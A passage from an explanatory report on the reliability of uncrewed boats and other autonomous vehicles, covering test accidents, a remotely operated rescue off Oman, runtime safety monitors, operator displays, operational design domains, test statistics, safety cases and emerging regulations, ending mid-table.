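The command was the immediate cause of the towing accident, but the boat's design mattered too. A single command could start the engine while the boat was under tow, so one slip could cause an accident. The same command would have been harmless with the boat floating free and nobody nearby, which makes the accident similar to a mode error.

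In Baltimore, the problem was how the team ran the test, not rough water or poor visibility. A team may have good reasons to switch off an anti-collision system, such as testing another function without interference, but people then have to prevent collisions themselves. Here, a reduced crew was trying to do that from a separate boat, on a river where members of the public were rowing. Because the anti-collision system was off, the collision provides no information about how well it works, and counting it as an autonomous navigation failure would be misleading.

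All of these accidents happened during tests, so testing can be harder on a system than service. Test teams often use unfinished software, put several boats close together and turn off normal protections. A boat's failure rate could fall when it enters service and then rise in its first storm.

### The rescue off Oman

The drone boat that stalled off California appears to have been a Corsair, Saronic's 24-foot model. Less than a year later, another Corsair helped rescue the crew of a US Army Apache helicopter. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that the Apache went down off Oman at about 3 a.m. on 9 June 2026 with two people on board. The Navy's Corsair picked them up and carried them to another place on the water, where another helicopter hoisted them aboard. The military said the rescue took about two hours, so most of it happened in the dark.

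It is less clear how much the boat did by itself. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry, says it "autonomously located and rescued" the crew, but AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* cites military officials who said an operator was piloting it remotely. AFP's account has the better source. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* also says people stay involved in the boat's operations through a data link, and attributes the stronger claims about its autonomy to Saronic.

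Software may still have helped to find the crew. TWZ reports that the Corsair can detect and track objects automatically, and DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) suggests that its sensors probably helped, but neither quotes anyone who confirms that. The boat may also have steered itself for part of the journey. On the available evidence, the rescue was remotely operated, possibly with help from automation, although several headlines used the word "autonomous".

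The rescue is still impressive because the boat, its sensors and its link all worked in the dark and in a conflict zone. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told AFP that these boats "aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue". A military spokesman said crews had practised the scenario in exercises, "but not quite necessarily like this". Having a remote operator probably helped, since a person can adapt a surveillance boat to a job its software was not designed to do.

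The rescue could also have been harder. The aviators were in stable condition, and the accounts do not mention high waves. Stars and Stripes (2026) notes that a drone would be of limited use to badly injured survivors with no medic there, and that some rescues need a large force to protect the people being recovered.

### Deployment without failure rates

Later figures for the Corsair include hours but not failures. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy’s Saronic Corsair USV Conducts First Drone Rescue at Sea* reports that the boats logged more than 15,000 hours and 79,000 nautical miles in 2025, with tests six days a week. AFP quotes Saronic's claim that in January 2026 a Corsair endured conditions that a human operator could not have, but it does not give a wave height or say how often anyone had to intervene.

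Combat reports can give the number of hits without the number of attempts. Janes reports that three Corsairs hit the port at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas in July 2026, the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many boats set out.

Larger vessels are now also entering service. The Navy ordered 30 medium-sized drone ships in September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). On 8 October an uncrewed ship became the first of its size to deploy with a carrier group when it left with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts. The Navy would not identify the ship to Vincent (2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime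 Executive, 2026) takes it to be *Seahawk*, one of the four ships from the Pacific voyage, because *Seahawk* had practised refuelling from a destroyer a few weeks earlier.

If that is right, the deployment could provide an unusually fair comparison. In early 2024 the Navy was developing two optical systems to help its ships tell false contacts from real obstacles, and it hoped to test both at sea by the end of that year. An intervention rate for *Seahawk* in 2026, counted the same way as before, would show whether the ship had improved. The Navy's acting secretary, Hung Cao, instead called the vessel "a force multiplier" when he announced the deployment. The deployment suggests that the Navy has some confidence in the ship, but it is not a measure of how well the ship works.

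Some of the missing information exists but is secret. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* mentions a classified assessment, completed by DOT&E in May 2024, of a Marine Corps drone boat that could launch small attack drones. GAO gave Congress a classified report on the Navy's autonomous vessels in March 2025, and its public summary leaves out the classified parts. The secrecy makes sense because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a boat loses track of other vessels, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Navy's confidence is justified.

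The cases that do become public are a skewed sample. The military confirmed the Oman rescue within a day, but the July 2025 collision became public about a month after it happened, because Reuters obtained videos of it. Publicity can also make drones look worse than they are. The Maritime Executive observes that people regularly cause collisions at sea, while accidents involving uncrewed boats attract extra attention.

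Ordinary faults get the least attention. The Saronic boat's stall off California would hardly have made the news if another boat had not run over it. The published figures don't show how often such stalls happen. It may have been the only one in the Corsairs' 15,000 hours of operation that year, which would make the boats remarkably reliable. But the figures are also consistent with one stall on every day of testing, or about 300 in total, which is one every 50 hours.

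## Which designs make failure easier to predict and to survive?

A designer who doesn't know how often a boat's software will fail can still limit the damage when it does. One common way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks the system as it runs and triggers a fallback when the system crosses set limits.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple one is ready to take over. The complex controller might be a neural network that nobody can test exhaustively. The simple one might only be able to stop the boat, but engineers can check it thoroughly. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote Lui Sha's later summary of the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". *Certified Control* (2021) describes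 a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is a standard for building such monitors into aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. The same design could also be used on a boat.

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as holding 9 metres per second.
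2. An input manager checks the sensor data and discards or flags values that are impossible or inconsistent with each other.
3. The monitor uses the checked data to work out whether the boat could still stop in time if it carried out the command.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command to the engine. Otherwise the switch connects the simple controller, which slows the boat.
5. Once the boat is safely within its limits again, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

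The monitor has to act well before a collision, while the simple controller can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be saved by any controller. The monitor also needs a margin, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases on how fast the vehicle's state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks. If a boat travels at 9 metres per second and its monitor checks every half second, the margin must be at least 4.5 metres.

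Engineers like this design because they can upgrade the complex controller without proving the whole system safe again. But ASTM advises against using a monitor to make up for a poor complex controller.

F3269 also requires designers to work out in which conditions the monitor can detect trouble and in which the simple controller can deal with it, and to use the system only where both are possible. Suppose a boat's monitor works in visibility down to 10 m, and its simple controller can stop the boat reliably in waves up to 1 m high. In clear air with 2 m waves, the monitor would detect an obstacle but the boat might not stop in time, so it should not operate in those conditions.

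The US Air Force has had a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors a human pilot instead of a complex controller. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still clear the ground by rolling level and pulling up, and it performs that maneuver itself when the pilot has almost run out of time to do so.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the average rate of descent, all three calls came within about four seconds. Auto GCAS took over around the third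 call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had a working radio link and understood the danger, but could do nothing about it in the time available.

### A boat in thickening mist

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that limits a car's speed according to how far away its lidar can reliably detect an obstacle. The same principle works for a boat in mist.

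Suppose the boat needs 2 seconds to detect an obstacle and reverse its engines, then slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it travels 2*v* metres before it starts to slow down and another *v*² metres before it stops. To stop before reaching an obstacle *R* metres away, the limit of its detection range, it has to keep *v*² + 2*v* below *R*, which gives a top speed of √(*R* + 1) − 1 metres per second.

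| Detection range | Top speed if obstacles are stationary | Top speed if another boat may approach at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 13.2 m/s | 9.0 m/s |
| 100 m | 9.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| 50 m | 6.1 m/s | 2.7 m/s |
| 20 m | 3.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 2.3 m/s | 0 |

The last column is lower because the other boat covers part of the distance. At these speeds the first boat can stop before the two meet, but the other boat still has to steer around it. Bansal and colleagues guarantee safety only around obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which would be a serious restriction in a harbour.

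The rule also fails if visibility drops faster than the boat can slow down. One second of braking from 6.1 metres per second shortens the boat's stopping distance by about 7 m. If the boat enters a fog bank at 9 metres per second and its detection range drops from 100 m to 20 m almost at once, it still needs nearly 100 m to stop, so the monitor would react correctly but too late. To avoid this, the boat would have to use a forecast or keep to a lower speed wherever fog is likely.

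### When the monitor has the same bad data

Now suppose that water on the camera lens makes the software estimate visibility at 100 m when it is really 20 m, so the monitor allows a speed of 9 metres per second. The boat detects a moored barge 20 m ahead and travels 18 m before its engines reverse. It hits the barge at about 8.9 metres per second, even though the complex controller, the monitor and the simple controller have all followed their rules.

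A sensor fault can mislead both the main and backup controllers in any design that feeds them from the same sensors. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design of this kind for drones. It protects a drone from faulty or hacked control software, but not from a blocked airspeed tube. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails, so their guarantee covers mistakes by the obstacle-detection software but not a lidar blinded by fog.

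Some invented figures show how much a shared sensor matters. Suppose the complex controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. The boat then has an accident about once in a million hours. If a fault in the shared sensor also makes both fail together once in 10,000 hours, accidents become about 100 times as frequent, and improving the monitor's software would hardly help.

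A protective function can cause an accident. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software meant to stop the nose from rising too far repeatedly pushed it down because a single sensor gave false readings.

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor a sensor that fails in different conditions, such as radar on a boat that steers by camera. F3269 requires the input manager to check that data are consistent, but this is a form of degradation detection and has its weaknesses. Watchkeeper WK042 crashed despite having such checks.

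Auto GCAS does nothing if a system it depends on has failed, because a navigation fault might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Doing nothing is sensible when a pilot is flying, but on an uncrewed boat with no communications link it would leave the complex controller unsupervised. Such a boat needs a last fallback that depends on as few sensors as possible. It could shut down its engine, for example, though that is safe only where the boat can drift.

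### Slowing down before stopping

The boat's speed rule is an example of graded degradation, in which a system reduces its performance as conditions get worse. A boat with a single hard limit might instead travel at 9 metres per second as long as it can detect obstacles 100 m away, and stop if it can't.

If both boats meet a 3 km stretch of mist with a detection range of 50 m, the graded one crosses it in about eight minutes at 6.1 metres per second. The boat with the hard limit stops and drifts, or burns fuel to hold its position. If a person is meant to take over when it stops, that person has to take over everything at once, in poor visibility. The hard limit also makes the boat stop and start repeatedly when the range hovers around 100 m. Designers can reduce this by making it wait until the range reaches, say, 120 m before it sets off again.

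A vehicle can limit its task or operating area as well as its speed. A survey boat could haul in its towed sonar so it can turn more sharply, then leave the shipping lane before stopping. Each step gives the operator more time to decide what to do next.

A hard limit is better when even a slight violation is unacceptable. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone concept from the German Aerospace Center in which a monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over people. Hard limits are also easier to test, and an operator has to remember only one number.

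Bansal and colleagues compared a full stop with a milder response in a driving simulator. They made the car's main software miss an obstacle and ran each version ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, while the monitored cars always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it. In that case, the car finished its route once with a monitor that could only brake to a halt, and seven times with a monitor that released the throttle for obstacles in the next lane.

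The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. The milder monitor also relies on the main software to locate the lanes. If that software gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the car is more likely to crash than with the cruder monitor.

Another possibility is to let the complex controller plan a new route before the monitor resorts to braking. In a separate simulator, the monitor did this by sending the controller information about the obstacle it had missed in its lane. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. It failed when the controller did not start changing lanes early enough.

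#### How extra modes cause new surprises

If designers make each step of a graded response a separate mode, operators have more to keep track of. A system with two modes has two possible changes, from one to the other and back, while a system with five has 20.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how an ordinary cruise control surprised Degani. He set it to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still engaged. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to coast. Just below 40 miles per hour, the cruise control opened the throttle and the car surged into an empty intersection. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to resume or had no speed set, so even a driver who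 understood the system perfectly could not have told from them what the car would do.

A boat that slows down in mist could surprise its operator by accelerating when the mist clears. Suppose it is limited to 3.6 metres per second and the operator asks for 9. The boat doesn't speed up, and the operator turns to another boat. Ten minutes later the mist clears and the first boat accelerates, perhaps while a support crew is coming alongside. Requiring the operator to confirm any increase in speed would prevent this, but it would add work for someone who supervises several boats.

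Protective functions can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that would avoid the ground first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft then crossed the boundary. Operators need to know this order of priority in advance, because an aircraft that leaves its permitted area to avoid the ground looks much like one that has failed.

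### What the operator needs to see

Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, distinguishes two causes of surprise, poor understanding of the automation and poor information about its current state, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. Better displays mainly help with the second.

Andre and Degani argue that an interface should show the current mode clearly enough that users don't have to remember what they did earlier. For the boat in mist, the display might read: "Limited to 3.6 m/s because detection range is 20 m. Will speed up to 9 m/s when mist clears. Stops below 10 m." The operator can then see the mode, the reason for it, what the boat will do next and how close it is to stopping. For autonomous ships, the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends charts that show how closely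 and how soon another vessel will pass, along with the collision-avoidance rule the ship is following. It also recommends fewer explanations when the operator is overloaded.

An operator has to know the lost-link plan before the link fails, because the vehicle can't update the display afterwards. The drone under the bridge could have shown "If signal is lost: climb to 60 m, then fly home" throughout the flight. That might have reminded the operator to choose a different fallback before flying under the bridge. Other people nearby need to know the plan too, including air traffic controllers and the crews of other boats.

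There is less evidence on how much such displays help. The cockpit experiments provide a baseline for how well pilots predict automation without them. Only four of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots correctly described, unprompted, how to abandon a take-off at low speed. A fair test would put the same question to pilots with and without a display of the next action. In an experiment cited in Woods's *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), explaining an AI's advice did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. The AI's help was sometimes useful and sometimes harmful, depending on the difficulty of the problem.

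#### How early to alert

In 1995, researchers measured when pilots would act to avoid the ground, to set the timing for Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that the pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

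The experiment measured the judgement of pilots who were watching the ground and expecting to pull up. A surprised supervisor who has been looking at another screen would need much longer. The Watchkeeper WK050 crew had six seconds and chose wrongly. An alert that leaves a remote operator only a few seconds is therefore of little use, and the machine has to act by itself.

Earlier alerts produce more false alarms. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to turn to a boat, understand its situation and decide what to do. If the detection range is shrinking by 1 m per second and the boat stops when it reaches 10 m, the alert has to come at 40 m. On many days the mist would cut the range to 40 m and then clear, so the operator would learn to ignore the alert. False alarms are even more damaging when the machine takes control. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary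 recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave pilots an off switch.

Some engineers object to relying on an emergency handover. Breaking Defense reports that autonomy engineer Igor Cherepinsky regards it as a crutch for programmers whose AI has reached its limits. In the same article, Paul Scharre calls it unreasonable to expect a person to "do nothing 99 percent of the time, and then leap in". It is better for the boat to slow down on its own within seconds and for the operator to decide within minutes whether it should continue, wait or come home.

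### Can engineers design surprise away?

Woods doubts that any combination of monitors, modes and displays can be complete. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) argues that every system has limits and will sometimes meet events beyond them, because its resources are finite and the world keeps changing. Nobody knows exactly where the limits are, and the people responsible for a system tend to overestimate them. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly once events push it past its limits.

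The limits are also "not static," as Woods said in Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*. Waymo, for example, kept the same rule for confirmation checks while its fleet outgrew it.

In a presentation, Woods (2015) rejects the belief that "A Little More Technology Will be Enough, This Time". In 2025 he presented findings from a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic protections sometimes failed and made the crew's job harder, and false alerts led crews to take the wrong action. Hidden connections between systems could also make backups fail together. These findings show how protections fail but not how often, because the researchers looked only at flights on which something had gone wrong.

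He concludes that organisations must keep some spare capacity to adapt, which usually means people with the time, skill and authority to depart from the plan.

Engineers who build runtime monitors accept that complex software will surprise them, but argue that they can make the surprises harmless. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding a learned component with monitors to "guarantee that there are no surprises" that affect safety. Better sensors and more data let a vehicle handle a wider range of conditions, and restricting where it operates keeps it out of conditions it can't handle. There is good evidence that these measures help. Radar let one robot keep track of its position in smoke that defeated its lidar, and Auto GCAS saved a pilot whom nobody could have reached in time.

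A hypothetical fleet shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 1,000 boats each run for 5,000 hours a year and meet conditions beyond their limits once every 100 hours, or 50,000 times a year across the fleet. If better sensing and stricter rules make these events 100 times rarer, 500 a year remain. Engineers have prevented 99% of the events, but operators still have to handle the rest, with much less practice. An operator who supervises one boat for 2,000 hours a year would go from 20 such events a year to one every five years.

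The engineers' case is strongest when the hazard is well understood and changes little. For an F-16 avoiding the ground, the terrain is fixed and the Air Force knows how the aircraft climbs. The case is weaker when the stated limits may be wrong. WK042 crashed within all its permitted weather limits, so restricting where it flew had not protected it.

Woods's argument is very hard to disprove, because any accident counts in its favour and a long safe record may only mean that the system has not yet reached its limits. Designers also can't use it to predict whether there will be 500 events a year or five. And people don't always adapt well. The crew of WK050 departed from the plan and destroyed an aircraft that would have recovered without their intervention.

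Human adaptation has worked best when people had time and some means of acting. The Fire Scout's operators had a second ground station, and the team at the German chemical plant had time to practise and a workshop to help. Such resources cost money and may go unused for months. Woods warns that organisations under pressure tend to cut them, because people who quietly prevent failures also make the need for spare capacity harder to see. The robotaxi company with 20 remote operators would find it easy to dismiss half of them after a quiet year, since fewer than three are busy on an ordinary day.

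## How can limits be found and stated before deployment?

Engineers can find many of a system's limits by testing and write them down for its users, though Woods may be right that nobody can know them all. The written statement of these limits is the operational design domain (ODD). A poor ODD might allow a boat to sail in "moderate weather with a good connection", which two operators could interpret differently and software could not check.

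### Limits that someone can measure

Each limit needs a quantity, a number and a way for the vehicle or its crew to measure the quantity. For an invented harbour patrol boat, part of the ODD might look like this.

| Condition | Vague limit | Measurable limit | How the boat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | No thick fog | At least 50 m | Visibility sensor on the mast |
| Sea | Moderate waves | Significant wave height up to 1 m, with at least 4 seconds between crests | Motion sensors in the hull |
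| Light | Not too dark | At least 1 lux when steering by camera | Light meter |
| Link | Good connection | 99% of messages arrive within 1 second, with no gap over 5 seconds | Time stamps on messages |

Significant wave height is the average height of the highest third of the waves. If a wave passes every five seconds, 1,000 waves pass in less than an hour and a half, and the highest is typically almost twice the significant height. A boat limited to a significant wave height of 1 m therefore has to survive an occasional wave of almost 2 m. The average delay on a communications link can also be misleading. If 99 messages take a tenth of a second and one takes 10 seconds, the average is only 0.2 seconds.

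For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environment (including weather, light, smoke and connectivity) and moving elements (such as traffic). The developer still has to choose the numerical limits, but a shared list lets a reader quickly see if the developer has left out smoke.

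The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, daylight, communications delay and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

The code gives each system on board its own ODD and gives the whole ship an "operational envelope". At nightfall a camera may leave its ODD while the ship, which also has radar, stays within its envelope. The code calls this a degraded state, and the ship can keep sailing. If the ship itself leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. If the crew or a remote operator finds that the fallback is not enough, they turn to a contingency plan. The distinction between degraded and fallback states is useful, but a later passage uses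 "fallback state" for a system that carries on at reduced performance, which is closer to the earlier meaning of a degraded state.

Under the code, a system should also be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. The humidity sensor on Watchkeeper WK042 shows how hard that can be. To allow for the sensor's error, the designers would have had to lower the humidity threshold for an icing report from 95% to 90.3%, which would have given the crew more false alerts.

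### Why single limits are not enough

Suppose a remote operator stops the patrol boat by sending it a command. On a perfect link, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice an obstacle and reverse the engines, and the boat then slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. Waves from behind reduce that rate to 0.4, and a slow link adds 1 second before the engines reverse. The table gives the stopping distance from a speed of 6 metres per second.

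| Conditions | Stopping distance | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Mist, calm sea, fast link | 48 m | 50 m |
| Clear air, waves from behind, fast link | 57 m | 200 m |
| Clear air, calm sea, slow link | 54 m | 200 m |
| Mist, waves from behind, slow link | 63 m | 50 m |

The boat can stop in time in each of the first three cases, so a team that tested one limit at a time would approve all of them. In the last case every condition is still within its own limit, but the boat needs 13 m more than it has to stop. A better ODD would add a rule for the combination, such as a top speed of 5.2 metres per second, at which the boat stops in just under 50 m.

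Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, since five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 combinations. A carefully chosen set of 16 runs can include every pair of levels from different conditions, but only a quarter of the triples. A boat that copes with smoke in the dark, and with a failed link in the dark, might still fail when smoke, darkness and a failed link occur together.

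Engineers can narrow down which conditions to test together by asking which occur together. A storm brings rain, spray, steep waves and a weaker communications link at the same time, so that combination deserves a test before a less likely one, such as thick fog in a gale. Similarly, the risk assessment under the IMO code should cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures.

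### From simulation to the first customers

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. A team can run 10,000 encounters in fog overnight. But a simulation tests the software only against conditions the modellers included. If simulated fog only shortens a lidar's range, the software is not tested against the false obstacles that real fog produces. The IMO code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but says simulation "should not replace full-scale testing".

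The next step is to connect the vehicle's real computer to simulated sensors and engines. Engineers call this hardware in the loop, and it can reveal timing faults. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to respond on the real computer instead of the 0.1 seconds assumed in the simulation, a boat moving at 9 metres per second travels another 1.8 m before it reacts. Investigators used such a rig to reproduce the crash of Watchkeeper WK031. Because the sensors are simulated, though, a rig can't show how a real camera behaves when spray wets its lens.

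Fault injection means deliberately feeding the system bad data or disabling parts of it. Testers might freeze a camera image, delay the radar or make two airspeed readings disagree. Under the IMO code, the test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, including inputs in the wrong order or at the wrong time. Testers can't try every possibility. Watchkeeper's 760 failures and alerts make 288,420 pairs, and testing each pair for one minute would take 200 days without a break. Testers have to pick the likely ones, such as two airspeed tubes that block in the same cloud. Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. An engineer might imitate a blocked tube by freezing its reading, but the reading from a really blocked tube drifts with height and can briefly recover.

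Cutting the link deliberately is one of the more valuable tests, because ordinary operation rarely exercises the lost-link software, as the Fire Scout's operators found. A thorough team would cut the link in five phases of a mission, in each direction alone and in both together, for three different lengths of time, and with and without satellite positioning. That makes 90 runs, and in some of them the link should return halfway through the fallback.

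Switching off a transmitter to test lost communications stops all messages, whereas a jammer may let some through late or garbled. The operators may also expect the cut, in which case the test shows little about surprise. Someone other than the operators should choose when to cut the link, then ask them what they think the vehicle will do next. The IMO code at least calls for remote operators to take part in realistic validation before the ship gets its certificates.

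Physical tests in bad conditions come next. In a smoke chamber, a team can set the visibility and repeat runs. The chamber can be smaller than the distances of interest, because light that crosses 20 m of smoke with 10 m visibility fades by the same fraction as light that crosses 200 m with 100 m visibility. This substitution works for a camera's contrast but less well for lidar, because a lidar echo is also much stronger from 20 m than from 200 m. Artificial smoke is also usually cool, so it doesn't reproduce the shimmering air near a fire.

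Sea trials take place in real waves, but teams cannot schedule a storm, and responsible ones head home before conditions become dangerous. They therefore tend to collect the least data close to the limits they are trying to find. The trials can also be hazardous themselves, as the Baltimore collision showed. Under the IMO code, a test plan should introduce no additional hazards, which would be a good rule for small boats too.

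A team can also use software to search for failures in simulation. The software varies the conditions from run to run and keeps the changes that bring the boat closer to a collision. If the boat fails in one in 10,000 combinations of conditions, random testing would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A search can be much faster if successive changes bring the boat steadily closer to failing. It loses that advantage when a fault produces no near misses, such as one that appears only when the link returns in the same tenth of a second as an alert. Some of the failures it finds will come from flaws in the simulator, so the team should repeat the worst ones on real hardware. Because the search favors bad conditions, the team can't use its results to estimate how often the boat would fail in service.

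The last method is staged release, in which a few vehicles start work in mild conditions, close to help, and the operator relaxes the restrictions as evidence accumulates. The IMO code allows for this through provisional certificates, which cover a fixed period and area. The country that registers a ship may issue one before the full-scale test, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the country has accepted any simulation results.

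A good record at one stage may be a poor guide to performance at the next. Results from a summer in a sheltered harbour are weak evidence about winter offshore, and a small fleet doesn't reveal the queue for help that a large one can create. After the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings called for robotaxi companies to face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Similarly, under the IMO code, the authorities may need to review the original assumptions if a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second.

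Software updates raise the same problem, since the updated vehicle differs from the one that passed its tests. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires separate tests for each new or revised operating state when the Pentagon's test office directs them. A change to how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. This is sensible because an operator could lose track of the mode at any new transition.

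### What sixty successful trials show

Suppose a boat completes 60 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and its chance of failing each one is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. A boat that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 60.

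| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

If only six of the 60 trials took place in heavy seas, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 39%. A boat that fails in 39% of its missions in heavy seas would still pass six in a row about one time in 20.

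The bound of about 5% holds only for the mixture of weather in the trials. For example, a boat that never fails in calm water but fails on 39% of missions in heavy seas would fail on 3.9% of its missions overall if a tenth of them were in heavy seas. If its owner then sent it somewhere with heavy seas half the time, the same boat would fail on almost 20%.

Rare conditions therefore need their own tests. It takes 59 successful trials in heavy seas to get the upper bound on the failure rate there below 5%. If the sea is rough one day in ten and the team runs one trial a day whatever the weather, that will take about 590 days. The team could instead go where the sea is rough. If it can run only 60 trials, it could do half of them in heavy seas and, if all succeed, get a bound of 9.5% for each kind of weather. It would then have to weight the two results by how often the boat will meet each kind.

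Independence is often the weakest assumption. Ten runs on one afternoon share the same waves, light and crew, so if the boat's problem is with waves from the other direction, the ten runs provide little more evidence than one. Fixing a fault also complicates the count. With one failure in 60 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.7%. A team that repairs the fault can't delete the failure and go back to 4.9%, the bound for 60 trials without a failure, because the repaired boat hasn't done those trials.

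The same method works for hours of operation, with 3 divided by the total hours. If the Corsair boats had run all 15,000 of their hours in 2025 without a failure, the upper bound on their failure rate would be one every 5,000 hours. If a tenth of those hours were in heavy seas, the bound for heavy seas would be one every 500 hours.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular job, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. Test results alone can't establish this. For the patrol boat, the main claim might be that it can work safely anywhere within its ODD. That claim depends on others, such as that the boat detects obstacles in time to stop and that its fallback works without a link. A reviewer could trace the obstacle-detection claim to the 60 trials, notice that only six were in heavy seas, and ask for more trials or a lower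 wave limit.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around this approach. It was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, including how the vehicle responds on leaving its ODD, and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. Under the standard, the developer should also keep checking the assumptions after deployment. For instance, if the safety case for the boat assumes that fog thickens slowly, the developer could count how often visibility halves within ten seconds.

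A safety case might have helped with Watchkeeper. Putting the argument in writing would have shown that the designers had no evidence for their belief that both airspeed tubes were unlikely to block at once, though someone would still have had to object.

Having a written safety case does not guarantee that anyone knows the system's limits. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

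### What the rules require

Rules on limits and testing differ in whom they bind, and several are unfinished. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that a voluntary version of the IMO code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version is planned for adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032.

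Part 108 is the planned US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. China's safety standard for automated driving will be mandatory, but 凤凰网科技 described it in July as an approval draft completed on 16 June.

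| Rule | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
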